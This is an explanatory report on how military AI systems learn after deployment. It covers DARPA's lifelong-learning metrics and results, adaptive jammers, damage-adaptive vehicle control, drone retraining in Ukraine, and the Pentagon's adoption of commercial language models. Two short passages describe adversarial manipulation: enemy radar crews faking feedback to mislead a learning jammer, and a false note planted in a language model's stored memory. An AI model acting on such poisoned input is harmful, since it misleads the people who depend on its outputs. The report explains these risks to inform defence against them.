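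Suppose a drone scores 20 at recognising vehicles and 10 at recognising traffic lights. Practising on vehicles raises those scores to 80 and 15. Practising on traffic lights then changes them to 72 and 85. Forward transfer is 15/10, or 1.5, because practising on vehicles helped a little with traffic lights. Backward transfer is 72/80, or 0.9, and performance maintenance is 72 − 80, or −8, because practising on traffic lights made the drone worse at recognising vehicles. If a system trained only on traffic lights also peaks at 85 but needs twice as much practice, the drone's sample efficiency is 2.

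These thresholds are strict, since any forgetting counts as a failure. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this standard can penalise a system too heavily. But the measures can also make a system look better than it is. A drone that improves from 1 to 10 on an unpractised task gets a forward transfer of 10 and is still bad at the task. A frozen model that learns nothing scores 1 on both kinds of transfer and exactly 0 on maintenance, a better maintenance score than many of the programme's systems achieved. The evaluators therefore insisted on reading the five measures together.

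The teams helped to define the measures by which DARPA would judge them, but an independent evaluator, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, produced the official scores. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022) sets out the measures formally.

### The scores

The table gives the teams' results from condensed lifetimes, except that Pennsylvania's robot followed a fixed sequence of search tasks. The figure after each ± is the standard deviation of the score across lifetimes.

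| Measure | Pennsylvania (robot) | Teledyne | HRL | Argonne | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 4.4 ± 11.3 | 0.56 ± 0.98 | −0.24 ± 5.73 | −4 ± 11 | −3.05 ± 1.76 |
| Forward transfer | 3.11 ± 2.36 | 11.69 ± 0.47 | 10.02 ± 4.92 | 4.6 ± 1.5 | 1.42 ± 0.11 |
| Backward transfer | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.19 ± 0.26 | 2.3 ± 1.6 | 1.0 ± 0.03 |
| Relative performance | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 2.49 ± 1.31 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 1.17 ± 0.11 |
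| Sample efficiency | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 2.74 ± 1.70 | 10.02 ± 13.88 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 16.18 ± 5.19 |

Every system met the threshold for forward transfer. HRL's driving system met every threshold except maintenance, which it narrowly missed. Teledyne's drone met all five thresholds, two of them narrowly, but beat DARPA's higher targets only on forward transfer and sample efficiency. Pennsylvania's maintenance score varied so much that its average could easily be above zero by chance (p = 0.17), even though it was higher than Teledyne's.

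The three versions that passed on maintenance were two variants of Teledyne's system, and Argonne's system in a simpler simulator. Across all five measures, Baker and colleagues report 52 passes out of 90 in one place and 45 out of 85 in another, both a little over half. Some of the 18 versions were early drafts or had a part changed on purpose, so the tally understates what the finished systems could do.

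The sizes of the scores are hard to compare across teams. Teledyne and HRL scored around 10 on forward transfer and SRI scored 1.42, but the difference may partly reflect how badly each system did before it learned anything. Some starting scores were so close to zero that the evaluators had to shift the scale before dividing by them.

### Quick learning against stable memory

Researchers have long described a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain what has already been learned. The one-weight model from earlier shows where this trade-off comes from. After learning task A, which left its weight at θ = 0, the model learns task B with a penalty of ½λθ² for moving away from 0. The weight settles at 90/(9 + λ), so a larger λ keeps it closer to 0 and better protects the model's skill at task A.

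| Protection (λ) | Final weight | Loss on old task A | Loss on new task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 81 | 1 | 0.5 | 364.5 |

Pennsylvania's team encountered this trade-off when it compared two classifiers on household objects, such as chairs, sofas and cushions. One used meta-learning, and the other was "factorised", meaning it separated knowledge shared by all tasks from knowledge specific to each. The meta-learned classifier learned faster, with a sample efficiency of 3.40 ± 0.46 against 1.61 ± 0.12, and had higher relative performance (2.38 against 1.94). But it forgot far more, with a maintenance score of −20.81 ± 15.22 against the factorised classifier's −0.44 ± 1.12. The team put its effort into the factorised design, which was more stable.

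That was a reasonable choice for a household robot, which has to remember the kitchen after it has learned the bedroom. But a system that forgets a task and can relearn it from a few examples might be good enough where somebody can supply the examples. The experiment's measure of forward transfer also could not capture the benefit of meta-learning, which appears only once the system has some data from the new task. The evaluators measured forward transfer before the system had seen any of that data, so the meta-learned classifier scored exactly 1.00, with no variation.

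The team's search robot went through a similar change. Its first version used a meta-learned system of internal rewards, which the team hoped would help it reuse knowledge. That version scored −60.1 ± 21.5 on maintenance. A switch to a factorised method raised the score to −14.0 ± 20.5, and further tuning brought it to 4.4 ± 11.3 by the third evaluation. The final robot kept its skills but learned each task less well than a specialist, with a relative performance of 0.88. Its sample efficiency fell from 1.88 to 0.83 between the last two evaluations, which Baker and colleagues take as a sign that robustness makes learning slower. The 1.88 figure had a standard deviation of 1.96, so the fall is weak evidence for their interpretation.

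*Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)* (Pilly, 2019) describes an early HRL experiment in which a network learned to predict the next frame of six Atari games, one game after another. Its error on old games rose by 134% without replay, but by less than 2% when it also trained on imitations of those games that it had generated itself. HRL's later driving system combined replay with ten other components, one of which protected important weights with a penalty much like λ.

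HRL cut the strength of that protection to a tenth and ran 15 matched pairs of dispersed lifetimes. If the one-weight model were right, the system should have learned more easily and forgotten more. Instead, maintenance seemed to improve, from −2.73 to 0.26, though the change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07, but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23.

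The team had predicted the gains. In a dispersed lifetime the first blocks are short, so the system leaves each task half-learned, and strong protection then preserves the half-learned version. The fall in sample efficiency is harder to explain. It may be because the measure counts practice up to the peak score, and a system that can keep improving reaches its peak later.

SRI's system consolidated what it had learned in a "sleep" phase, in which it trained on imitations of its past experience. Its maintenance score was −5.68 when it slept on a hand-set schedule and −0.53 when it slept after detecting that the task had changed, though the uncertainty on both figures is large. SRI's final system gained in speed, but its maintenance score of −3.05 was about the same as the −3.41 scored by an ordinary learner without this machinery on the same kind of lifetime. This may be because four of the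 six tasks were combat tasks with similar rewards, so an ordinary learner had less to forget.

Across all the teams' runs, maintenance had almost no correlation with forward transfer (0.06) and a weak negative correlation with sample efficiency (−0.25). If stability and quick learning traded off at a fixed rate, both figures should be much more negative. The trade-off looks more like a tendency that good design can reduce, for instance by protecting a skill only after the system has learned it properly.

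### What the simulators left out

All five case studies took place in simulation, and Teledyne's shows how much a simulator can help. Its drone had learned to recognise vehicles from the ground. From 30 metres up, it mistook sedans for vans, and its uncertainty score rose. The drone descended until it could identify each car reliably, then tracked the cars as it climbed again and used the labels from below to learn how they looked from above. When it encountered two fire trucks, a type of vehicle it had never seen, it stored them as separate unknown objects until a human operator gave both the same name.

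The drone taught itself in a simulator that gave every object a unique identification number, so it could not confuse one car with another as it climbed. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues note that a working system would need its own tracker. If that tracker slipped from a car to a nearby van, the drone would learn a wrong label, with no indication that it was wrong. People also defined the tasks and their boundaries in advance.

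Argonne designed its system for very small devices, inspired by insect brains, which run on about a milliwatt. It ran the same tasks in two simulators. In L2Explorer, the system scored −4 ± 11 on maintenance and 1.2 ± 0.6 on relative performance. In the other, a plainer world with simpler objects, it scored 15 ± 10 and 5 ± 3.4 respectively. If switching simulators makes this much difference, moving to the real world could make more.

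The choice of underlying score also affects the results. Teledyne first measured its drone by accuracy, with partial credit for answering "unknown", and later by precision, which ignored the unknowns. With accuracy, the month-12 version scored 1.99 on maintenance, which is a pass. When the team reran that version with precision on one of the month-12 test sequences, it scored −32.24, a severe failure. Teledyne had good reasons for the change, since the accuracy scores had bunched up near the maximum, but the maintenance measure needs careful handling if it can vary this much with the underlying score.

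A sixth measure, performance recovery, failed. It was meant to show whether a system recovered faster from each new disruption, by counting how much practice it needed to regain its old score and checking whether that number fell over its lifetime. Some systems never regained their old score, and the results for the rest were too noisy to use. Teledyne's result at month 12 was −31.88 ± 61.81. The programme dropped the measure soon afterwards. This is a serious gap for military use, because a commander would want to know how long a system stays unreliable after an enemy does something new. It also means that nobody found out whether Pennsylvania's fast but forgetful classifier could quickly relearn what it had lost.

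The other measures do not show absolute skill, because they compare a system only with its earlier self or with a specialist. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) explains that SRI's team partly made up for this by comparing its agent's reward at each test with the final reward of a fully trained specialist. Baker and colleagues recommend adding a simple pass mark for each task.

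The five measures also leave out the amount of computing required, even though limited resources are part of the scalability condition. A rough check on early versions found that learning several tasks took 1.27 to 2.53 times as much computing per unit of practice as learning one. The lifetimes were also short. HRL's had three tasks with two variants each, whereas vehicles and aircraft stay in service for years.

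Another omission is safety, since the public results show how well the systems learned and remembered but not how much damage they might do while learning. DARPA wanted systems that learned within safety limits, and HRL's design had two components for this, a set of reflexes and a meta-learned "instinct" network. HRL's slides for the 2021 workshop list a separate measure of safe adaptation, called "learn burn", but give no score for it.

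Some of the work continued outside the simulators. Teledyne put its learning algorithm into existing software that identifies targets in radar images, and reported accuracy gains of up to 30% in unfamiliar conditions. In a recycling sorter, the algorithm recognised 27 kinds of object with 88% accuracy, against 64% for a standard classifier. The company rated the sorter at 6 to 7 on the nine-point scale of technology readiness, and government uses of the algorithm at 4 to 6. At the 2021 workshop, Teledyne said it was testing the system on its SkyRaider drone, but the final report's list of transitions does not include the drone.

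### Continual learning in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Hava Siegelmann, then L2M's manager, predicted that fixed methods "will quickly give way to systems capable of learning in the field". This has only partly happened. Much of the research has moved on to large language models, which developers still update by training and releasing new versions. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) sorts recent work by whether a model learns during its broad initial training, fine-tuning for particular tasks, or alignment, which trains it to behave as people want. Each later stage can damage what an earlier one achieved.

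Researchers have made progress on limiting that damage. Hou and colleagues describe a way to add new text to a model's initial training by mixing in a small amount of the old text and temporarily increasing the size of the learning steps. In tests on models with up to ten billion weights, this kept the loss of earlier knowledge close to negligible. Training a model on its own attempts also tends to cause less forgetting than training it on answers from elsewhere, which can move the model further from its previous behaviour.

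The larger change is that newer systems store some of what they learn outside the model, in long-term memories, libraries of reusable skills and rules of conduct that they revise from experience. Earlier researchers assumed that a system would store what it learned in its weights.

However, learning outside the weights does not prevent forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a 2026 paper, compared eight methods of teaching one language model with eight billion weights three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and biology. One method left the weights alone and kept rewriting the model's instructions. The model's performance on the financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly back to its starting level after the method rewrote the instructions for biology. A method called self-distillation, which changes the weights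 but pulls the model towards its own earlier answers, learned more steadily and was the only one to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. L2M's teams ran into much the same trade-off in a very different kind of system.

The researchers then tested the opposite problem, which they call "catastrophic memorizing", where a model retains a fact that is no longer true. They used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, along with others that had not. The self-distillation methods that had been good at keeping knowledge were poor at replacing it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, handled changed facts better but was sensitive to errors in the reward. A military system would probably need both abilities, since it has to keep recognising last year's vehicles and also stop treating a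 destroyed bridge as open.

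## Do any military systems in use learn in the field?

Nobody has publicly shown that a military system in service learns on board during a mission. Electronic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals, comes closest, but its best-documented learning system was still in development in 2025. Armed forces do retrain systems between missions, and some have cut the time this takes from months to days.

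These forms of adaptation are easy to mix up. Suppose a jammer, which transmits signals to confuse an enemy's radar, meets an unfamiliar radar. Its first technique fails, but another works. If the jammer then changes its own model so that it starts with the successful technique next time, it has learned on board. If the model stays fixed and the jammer only switches techniques in response to the radar, a frozen model has adapted to its input. If engineers later use a recording from the flight to update the model, that is offline retraining. On a single flight, a pilot might not be able to tell on-board learning from a frozen model.

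| System | Kind of adaptation | Public status | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, jams unfamiliar radars | On board is the goal, but the Navy's version may be frozen | In development for the F/A-18 | Official cost and schedule reports |
| BLADE, jams unfamiliar radios | On board | Flight-tested by 2016, programme complete | Contractor's account |
| LINC, steers damaged vehicles | On board | Tested on small boats and robots | Contractor's test figures |
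| CADS, identifies radars | Probably a frozen model | On some F-16s | Contractors' claims |
| F-35 Project Overwatch, identifies radars | Offline retraining | Flight-tested | Contractor's account |
| X-62A, flies air combat | Offline retraining | Test aircraft | Official account of flights |
| US Navy mine-hunting drones | Offline retraining | Used in an exercise, larger contract in 2026 | Navy's and supplier's figures |
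| Ukrainian attack drones | Offline retraining, frozen in flight | In combat | Officials and press reports |

### Jamming unfamiliar radars and radios

Military aircraft usually recognise a radar by comparing its signal with a stored library. Trevithick (2026), in *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*, describes how this failed on patrols along NATO's eastern edge after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American pilots knew they were looking at an SA-20, a Russian air-defence system, but their F-35s did not identify it. The radar may have been using a mode that Russia reserves for wartime. The aircraft flagged the signal, and troops on the ground updated the data and loaded it into the jets.

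Jamming depends on similar work by specialists. *From the JED Archives* (Haystead, 2023) describes a Navy-run team that develops new jamming techniques and sends them to the fleet every month. Monthly updates are slow if the enemy can change a radar's behaviour in software.

DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) set out to do this work in flight. According to DARPA, the system isolates an unknown radar signal from other signals, works out what threat the radar poses, generates and transmits a countermeasure, and judges from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure worked. The system needs that judgement to learn, but the judgement is hard to trust because the aircraft cannot see the enemy operator's screen. A radar crew that knew about the system could act as though the jamming had succeeded and so teach it a useless technique.

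Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) applied the same idea to radio communications. According to DARPA's *BLADE*, the programme was meant to replace slow, manual laboratory work with countermeasures that a system creates in the field. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA, Lockheed Demo Cognitive Electronic Warfare System* (2016) reports that in flight tests Lockheed Martin announced in June 2016, a modified Piper Navajo, a small propeller aircraft, picked up signals from military radios, mobile phones and data links. Lockheed Martin (2016) said the system could counter advanced threats in "minutes, not months". The company's contract was worth about $29.4 million, according to AFCEA's *DARPA Awards BLADE Phase 3 Contract*. DARPA now lists BLADE as complete and names no equipment in service that came from it.

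Much more is public about the history of ARC. In 2016 DARPA gave the contractor BAE Systems another $13.3 million to get the system ready for production, according to Breaking Defense's *DARPA Ups Funding for Autonomous Electronic Warfare Work* (2016). BAE said that ARC had already countered advanced threats in a "closed-loop" test, in which the simulated threat reacts to the jamming. The next step was to test it against the most advanced radars the United States owned.

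The Navy then took up ARC as a software upgrade for the ALQ-214, a jammer that protects F/A-18 fighters, and hired the contractor Leidos in February 2019. According to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2022), Leidos had done about 77% of the work by December 2022, but it expected a final cost of $90.7 million on a contract then priced at about $77 million. The Pentagon attributed the delays to the complexity of the task, a shortage of available experts and problems with laboratory components. The Marine Corps had already dropped its plan to put ARC on its own F/A-18s.

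Leidos was due to finish by February 2024, according to Shephard Media's *Leidos to help improve F/A-18 electronic countermeasures*. But HigherGov's *Electronic Warfare Development*, which summarises the Navy's June 2025 budget request, still lists ARC software as under development. The Navy has also paid Raytheon $80 million to build a prototype that could replace the ALQ-214 on the newer F/A-18E/F, according to Defense and Munitions. In 2023 the Navy planned to have the replacement ready in 2027. ARC may therefore reach the fleet just as the jammer it upgrades is being replaced, though it could still be useful because the Navy expected to keep some ALQ-214s until 2042.

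It is also unclear whether the Navy's version of ARC will learn in flight. The acquisition report describes better detection and jamming of radars missing from the aircraft's data files. A frozen model could do that if its training covered a wide enough range of radars. Colonel Tamara Campbell, who managed the Navy programme, went further in Haystead's article, saying that ARC uses machine learning to "autonomously develop intelligent algorithms" for any radar threat it detects. This sounds like on-board learning, but it could also describe a fixed program that builds a new jamming signal each time.

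Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether any military system in use learns in the field. The acquisition report details ARC's costs and delays but gives no score for how well it counters a radar, so outsiders can't tell whether it works. The US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) repeatedly ends its descriptions of jamming work with "Classified discussion available upon request". A secret system elsewhere may already do what ARC was supposed to do.

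A related Navy project, Reactive Electronic Attack Measures, funded software that would choose a jamming technique for an unrecognised radar and adjust it as the radar responded. Northrop Grumman received a $7.2 million contract for it in 2018. Haystead reports that five years later the Navy was still considering whether to move some of the project's functions into the Next Generation Jammer.

Simpler equipment has got further towards deployment. Raytheon's Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System (CADS) adds AI to an existing receiver that warns pilots of enemy radars. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the company finished flight tests in February 2025 and expected the Air Force to start buying CADS that year. According to an announcement about Raytheon's partner Deepwave, carried by CoastTV, the Air National Guard has deployed CADS on its F-16s. If so, AI is already helping pilots to identify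 radars. But the companies describe CADS as analysing signals in real time, which a model can do without learning from them.

Karen Zita Haigh, a specialist in the field, would not call such a system cognitive on that basis alone. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), she distinguishes static models, like those that scan luggage at airports, from systems that learn from their own actions with little human supervision. She blames slow progress mainly on purchasing rules, contracts and poor cooperation between the services. ARC's history only partly supports her view, because the Pentagon first blamed its delays on the difficulty of writing the software.

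The Air Force would also have to change how it updates its aircraft. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* found that the current system for reprogramming electronic warfare equipment was not designed for the speed now required. RAND still expects that system to keep important roles after aircraft can learn in flight.

### Vehicles that adapt to damage

On-board learning is easier when a machine can quickly check its own results. DARPA's Learning Introspective Control programme (LINC) applies it to vehicles that are damaged or meet conditions their designers did not expect. Every automatic vehicle has a control law, a rule that turns sensor readings into commands for the rudder, wheels or engine. DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control* says LINC aims to update this rule in real time, and that continual adaptation would be an advantage because military equipment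 stays in service for so long.

Suppose, for example, that a boat normally turns by two degrees a second for each degree of rudder, and damage halves that. To turn at ten degrees a second, a fixed controller sets the rudder at five degrees, and the boat turns at only five degrees a second. An adaptive controller compares the predicted turn rate with the actual one, lowers its estimate of the rudder's effect and sets the rudder at ten degrees. It needs no label from a person, because it can measure the boat's motion within seconds. A jammer's feedback is rarely as clear, and an enemy can fake it more easily.

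Aurora Flight Sciences and two MIT laboratories built a LINC controller for land, sea and air vehicles. Aurora says they tried it in late 2025 on a 1.5-metre uncrewed boat that had to hold its position relative to a 5-metre one. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs* gives the results.

| Who was in control | Recovery time | Time in the safe zone |
|---|---|---|
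| A person | Baseline | 63% |
| A person with AI help | 34% shorter | 82% |
| AI guidance | 61% shorter | 94% |

AI guidance cut the time outside the safe zone from 37% to 6%. However, these figures compare the AI with a person, and an ordinary autopilot might also hold a boat in place better than a person can, so they do not show how much of the gain came from learning. A test against a fixed controller on the same boat, with the same faults, would show how much learning contributed.

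LINC has also run on land. According to DARPA (2024), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories used small Army robots as stand-ins for larger vehicles, with a controller the size of a mobile phone. The controller is small enough to fit on most vehicles, but neither test involved a full-size military vehicle in service.

### Aircraft that return with new software

DARPA and the Air Force test software pilots in the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme had first trained such pilots to fight in simulators. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022 several developers loaded their software into the X-62A and flew it over several days.

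Within a year the software was flying mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. The team began with defensive moves and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Edwards Air Force Base says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

This shows how fast the team could revise the aircraft, but not how much the software learned. Retraining a neural network can change millions of weights without altering any code, and even extensive code changes may involve no learning. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives a better idea of how the software learns. Its team trains the software on powerful computers and in simulators, flies it to find out where the simulator was wrong, updates it with the flight data and can fly the new version within hours. An official there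 attributes this speed to the X-62A's safety system, which lets the team test new software without putting the aircraft's airworthiness in doubt. An ordinary fighter squadron has no comparable way to test unproven software.

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, moves from dogfights to battles between groups of aircraft that are too far apart to see each other. Lockheed Martin (2024) announced an 18-month contract to build fast approximate models of aircraft, sensors and electronic warfare for the programme. The work is partly meant to make the simulations match real equipment more closely, so developers should have less to correct after each flight.

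Lockheed Martin has also tried quick retraining on the F-35. In Project Overwatch, which it announced in February 2026, an AI model helped to identify radars, and the pilot saw its answer alongside the existing system's. After the flight, engineers used an automated tool to label new signals, retrained the model "within minutes" and loaded it for the next flight. This is the company's account of its own test. Trevithick notes that nobody has said how long the whole process took, including getting the data off the aircraft and the new model back on. He calls a system that updates itself in flight a "holy grail" of electronic warfare, which suggests he thinks it is far off.

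The company makes a bolder claim about Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* says that machine learning on each ship lets the system "learn and adapt" and that the software "continually gets smarter". Frequent updates from engineers on shore would explain this without any learning on the ship. The same article describes automated testing against a certified version of the software, and says that a process that took months now takes days or hours. Trevithick reports that the company sent updates over the air to ships in the Red Sea to help them counter drones and missiles.

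### Mine-hunting drones

An underwater drone that hunts for mines sorts sonar images into likely mines and harmless objects. It cannot easily learn from its mistakes because it may never receive confirmation of whether an object it passed was a mine or a rock, so a person has to check and label the images. The US Navy has therefore tried to speed up retraining with help from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology.

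The Navy used the new tools in an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives the official result, and Domino Data Lab's *Case Study* gives a supplier's figures for the same line of work.

| Source | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and Defense Innovation Unit | Updating a model | 6 months | A few days |
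| Domino Data Lab | Putting a model on a drone | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab | Retraining a model | 12 months | 2 weeks |

The Navy describes its result as a 97% reduction, which would leave five or six days. Domino reports a smaller improvement, although as a supplier it has an incentive to make its product look good. The two may have counted different steps, or the Navy may have reported an especially quick update during the exercise. By both accounts, retraining now takes days or weeks, but neither set of figures shows how many more mines the updated models found.

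In 2026 the US Navy signed a $100 million deal with the AI firm Domino, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*. Domino's software will monitor detection models in use, so that operators can spot failures and send out corrections without waiting for a laboratory to train a new model. Domino's chief executive gave the example of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic that then had to work in the Strait of Hormuz. The drones themselves would not be learning, because operators would still find the failures and order the corrections.

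### Retraining drones in Ukraine

Developers have more reason to update drones quickly in the war in Ukraine than in any exercise, because both sides keep changing their equipment and tactics. Even there, the public evidence suggests that people do the retraining. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning could carry out tasks they had trained for, such as recognising or homing in on a target, but needed people to retrain them for new or complex surroundings. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that by May 2026 Ukrainian drones were using machine vision over the last few hundred metres before impact. A model can follow a moving target this way without updating its weights.

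Ukraine's main advantage is its data. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the country opened its battlefield data to allies who want to train drone software. The defence ministry keeps control of the data, according to DroneXL (2026). Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers send their training code to a secure platform, which trains the model, and that they cannot copy the footage. This protects the data, but it means developers have to go through the ministry whenever they want to retrain on it.

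Turning new footage into a better model takes work. *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, from Euromaidan Press, reports developers saying that battlefield data varies widely in quality and that cleaning and labelling it is among the slowest and most expensive parts of the work. DARPA's programme on learning with fewer labels addressed the same problem. Some Ukrainian manufacturers now offer drones by subscription with continuing software updates, according to *Ukraine Offers AI Battlefield Training Data to Drone Partners*, which cites the New York Times. Those updates might include retrained models, but they could equally be for navigation or radio links.

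There are no reliable public figures for how often developers retrain the model on any particular Ukrainian drone, or how long a new version takes to reach the front. Ukraine has good reason to keep them secret, since they would help Russia estimate how long a new decoy or paint scheme would keep working.

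## How do armed forces use general-purpose models built by civilian companies?

Companies train general-purpose models broadly enough that they can be adapted to many tasks. The Pentagon, the best-documented military user, relies on them mainly for office work and is also moving them onto classified networks and into cyber defence. As with jammers and drones, nobody has publicly shown one of these models changing its own weights in military service. They adapt through the inputs people give them or through retraining.

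### Why the Pentagon now buys its models

At the start of 2025, about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI. They relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The Pentagon has since turned to the large commercial developers.

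Private spending on AI explains much of the change. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that leading AI companies raised more than $120 billion in 2025, and that private spending on AI infrastructure passed $400 billion. That infrastructure spending is about a thousand times what DARPA planned to spend each year under its AI Next initiative. Stanley concluded that the Pentagon should use commercial AI rather than try to compete with it.

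The companies had also solved much of the problem behind DARPA's Transfer Learning and Learning with Less Labels programmes. Because a large language model has already trained on a wide range of text, a user can often explain a new task in a sentence or show the model two examples. A defence ministry that wants an adaptable system therefore no longer has to pay for the outer loop. As Stanley points out, it still has data from real operations and the chance to test systems in them.

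In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Stanley says his office has since cut the time to award one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

Most staff use the models through GenAI.mil, a platform that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and the Pentagon added it and xAI's Grok at the end of August. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that three million military and civilian workers have access.

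Usage has grown quickly, but the official figures conflict. In September 2026 Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about 500,000 of them used it almost every day. In the same week, a senior official gave the higher figure reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The platform cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so one of the figures must be out of date or count something else.

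The counts of agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps, differ more. On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them. Two weeks later Stanley testified to a figure of just over 60,000. One count may include every agent ever made and the other only those in use. Neither count measures how much work the agents save. Stanley's examples are modest tasks, such as searching federal law or answering questions about the law of armed conflict.

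The May announcement also covered agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that Anthropic was not among them. Mazol said in September that the models would spread to secret and top-secret networks and to the most closely held programmes.

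Some of the Pentagon's AI already supports combat. Stanley says the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for commanders, and a related data platform enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. He says in one place that they cut targeting "from days into seconds" and in another that they cut the time needed to coordinate it from weeks to hours. Maven began in 2017 with software that searched drone video. Stanley does not separate the contribution of general-purpose models from that of the rest of the system.

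During the same campaign, according to Stanley, Iran aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Commercial AI's vulnerability to such attacks, previously hypothetical, is now a practical reason to run models on soldiers' own devices.

### Prompts, memory and fine-tuning

Suppose an enemy introduces a relay drone after a model's training has ended, and intercepted messages call it "Lantern". The model's training data won't include this use of the name, but an analyst can paste in a short description of the drone along with the messages, and the model will use that description straight away. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

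Stored memory makes the lesson last longer. The software around the model saves a note that "Lantern" means the relay drone. When a later question mentions the word, the software finds the note and adds it to the prompt. But a false note, whether written by mistake or planted by an enemy, will mislead the model every time the software retrieves it, until somebody corrects it.

Fine-tuning stores a lesson in the model's weights. Engineers collect examples, perhaps thousands of messages with the correct interpretation of each, train the model on them, then test and issue the new version. The lesson no longer takes up space in the prompt, and the model can learn things that are hard to write down, such as how a particular headquarters words its reports. But a bad lesson is harder to find in the weights than in a written note, and training, unlike adding a note, can make the model forget things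 it learned earlier.

Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, so engineers often freeze the original and train a small correction, a method called low-rank adaptation. If one layer of the model is a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the corrected layer is

W + BA,

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The Pentagon could keep a separate correction for each region and remove one that went wrong. The correction fits only the model it was trained on, however. If the Pentagon changes supplier, it can take its prompts, notes and training examples along, but it has to do the fine-tuning again.

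Stanley's testimony sets out plans for three levels of computing centre, which would make much more of this possible.

| Level | Power | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| National | More than 100 megawatts | Train the largest models on classified data |
| Regional | More than 10 megawatts | Fine-tune models for a region's equipment or dialects |
| Tactical | Up to 1 megawatt | Analyse video and signals near the fighting, even with no connection |

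Fine-tuning would therefore happen mainly at the regional centres, and units at the front would run models that people had trained elsewhere. This is still offline retraining, though closer to the user than before. The national centres would also let the Pentagon train its own large models, which conflicts somewhat with Stanley's advice not to compete with industry.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of "military-tuned" models from the leading companies. The term could mean that the models have new weights or instructions, or that they refuse fewer requests. Another reason Stanley wants specialised models is that he worries the Pentagon will run out of computing capacity. A small model suited to its task needs less computing power than a large general-purpose one.

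### Models that write their own training data

In all these methods, a person or a separate program decides what the model should learn. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025) let the model make part of that decision. Their method, SEAL, is meta-learning in the strict sense, with two nested loops.

In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. A program fine-tunes the model on this text using low-rank adaptation, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

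In the outer loop, the model writes several self-edits for each passage. The program tries each one, keeps those that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more like them. In symbols, a model with weights θ reads a passage C and writes a self-edit E. The inner loop produces new weights θ′ = Train(θ, E), and the outer loop adjusts θ so that θ′ will, on average, answer more questions about C correctly.

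The main test used a model with seven billion weights.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the material. After practice at rewriting, a small model produced notes that scored about the same as those from a far larger model, and the difference is too small to show which notes were better.

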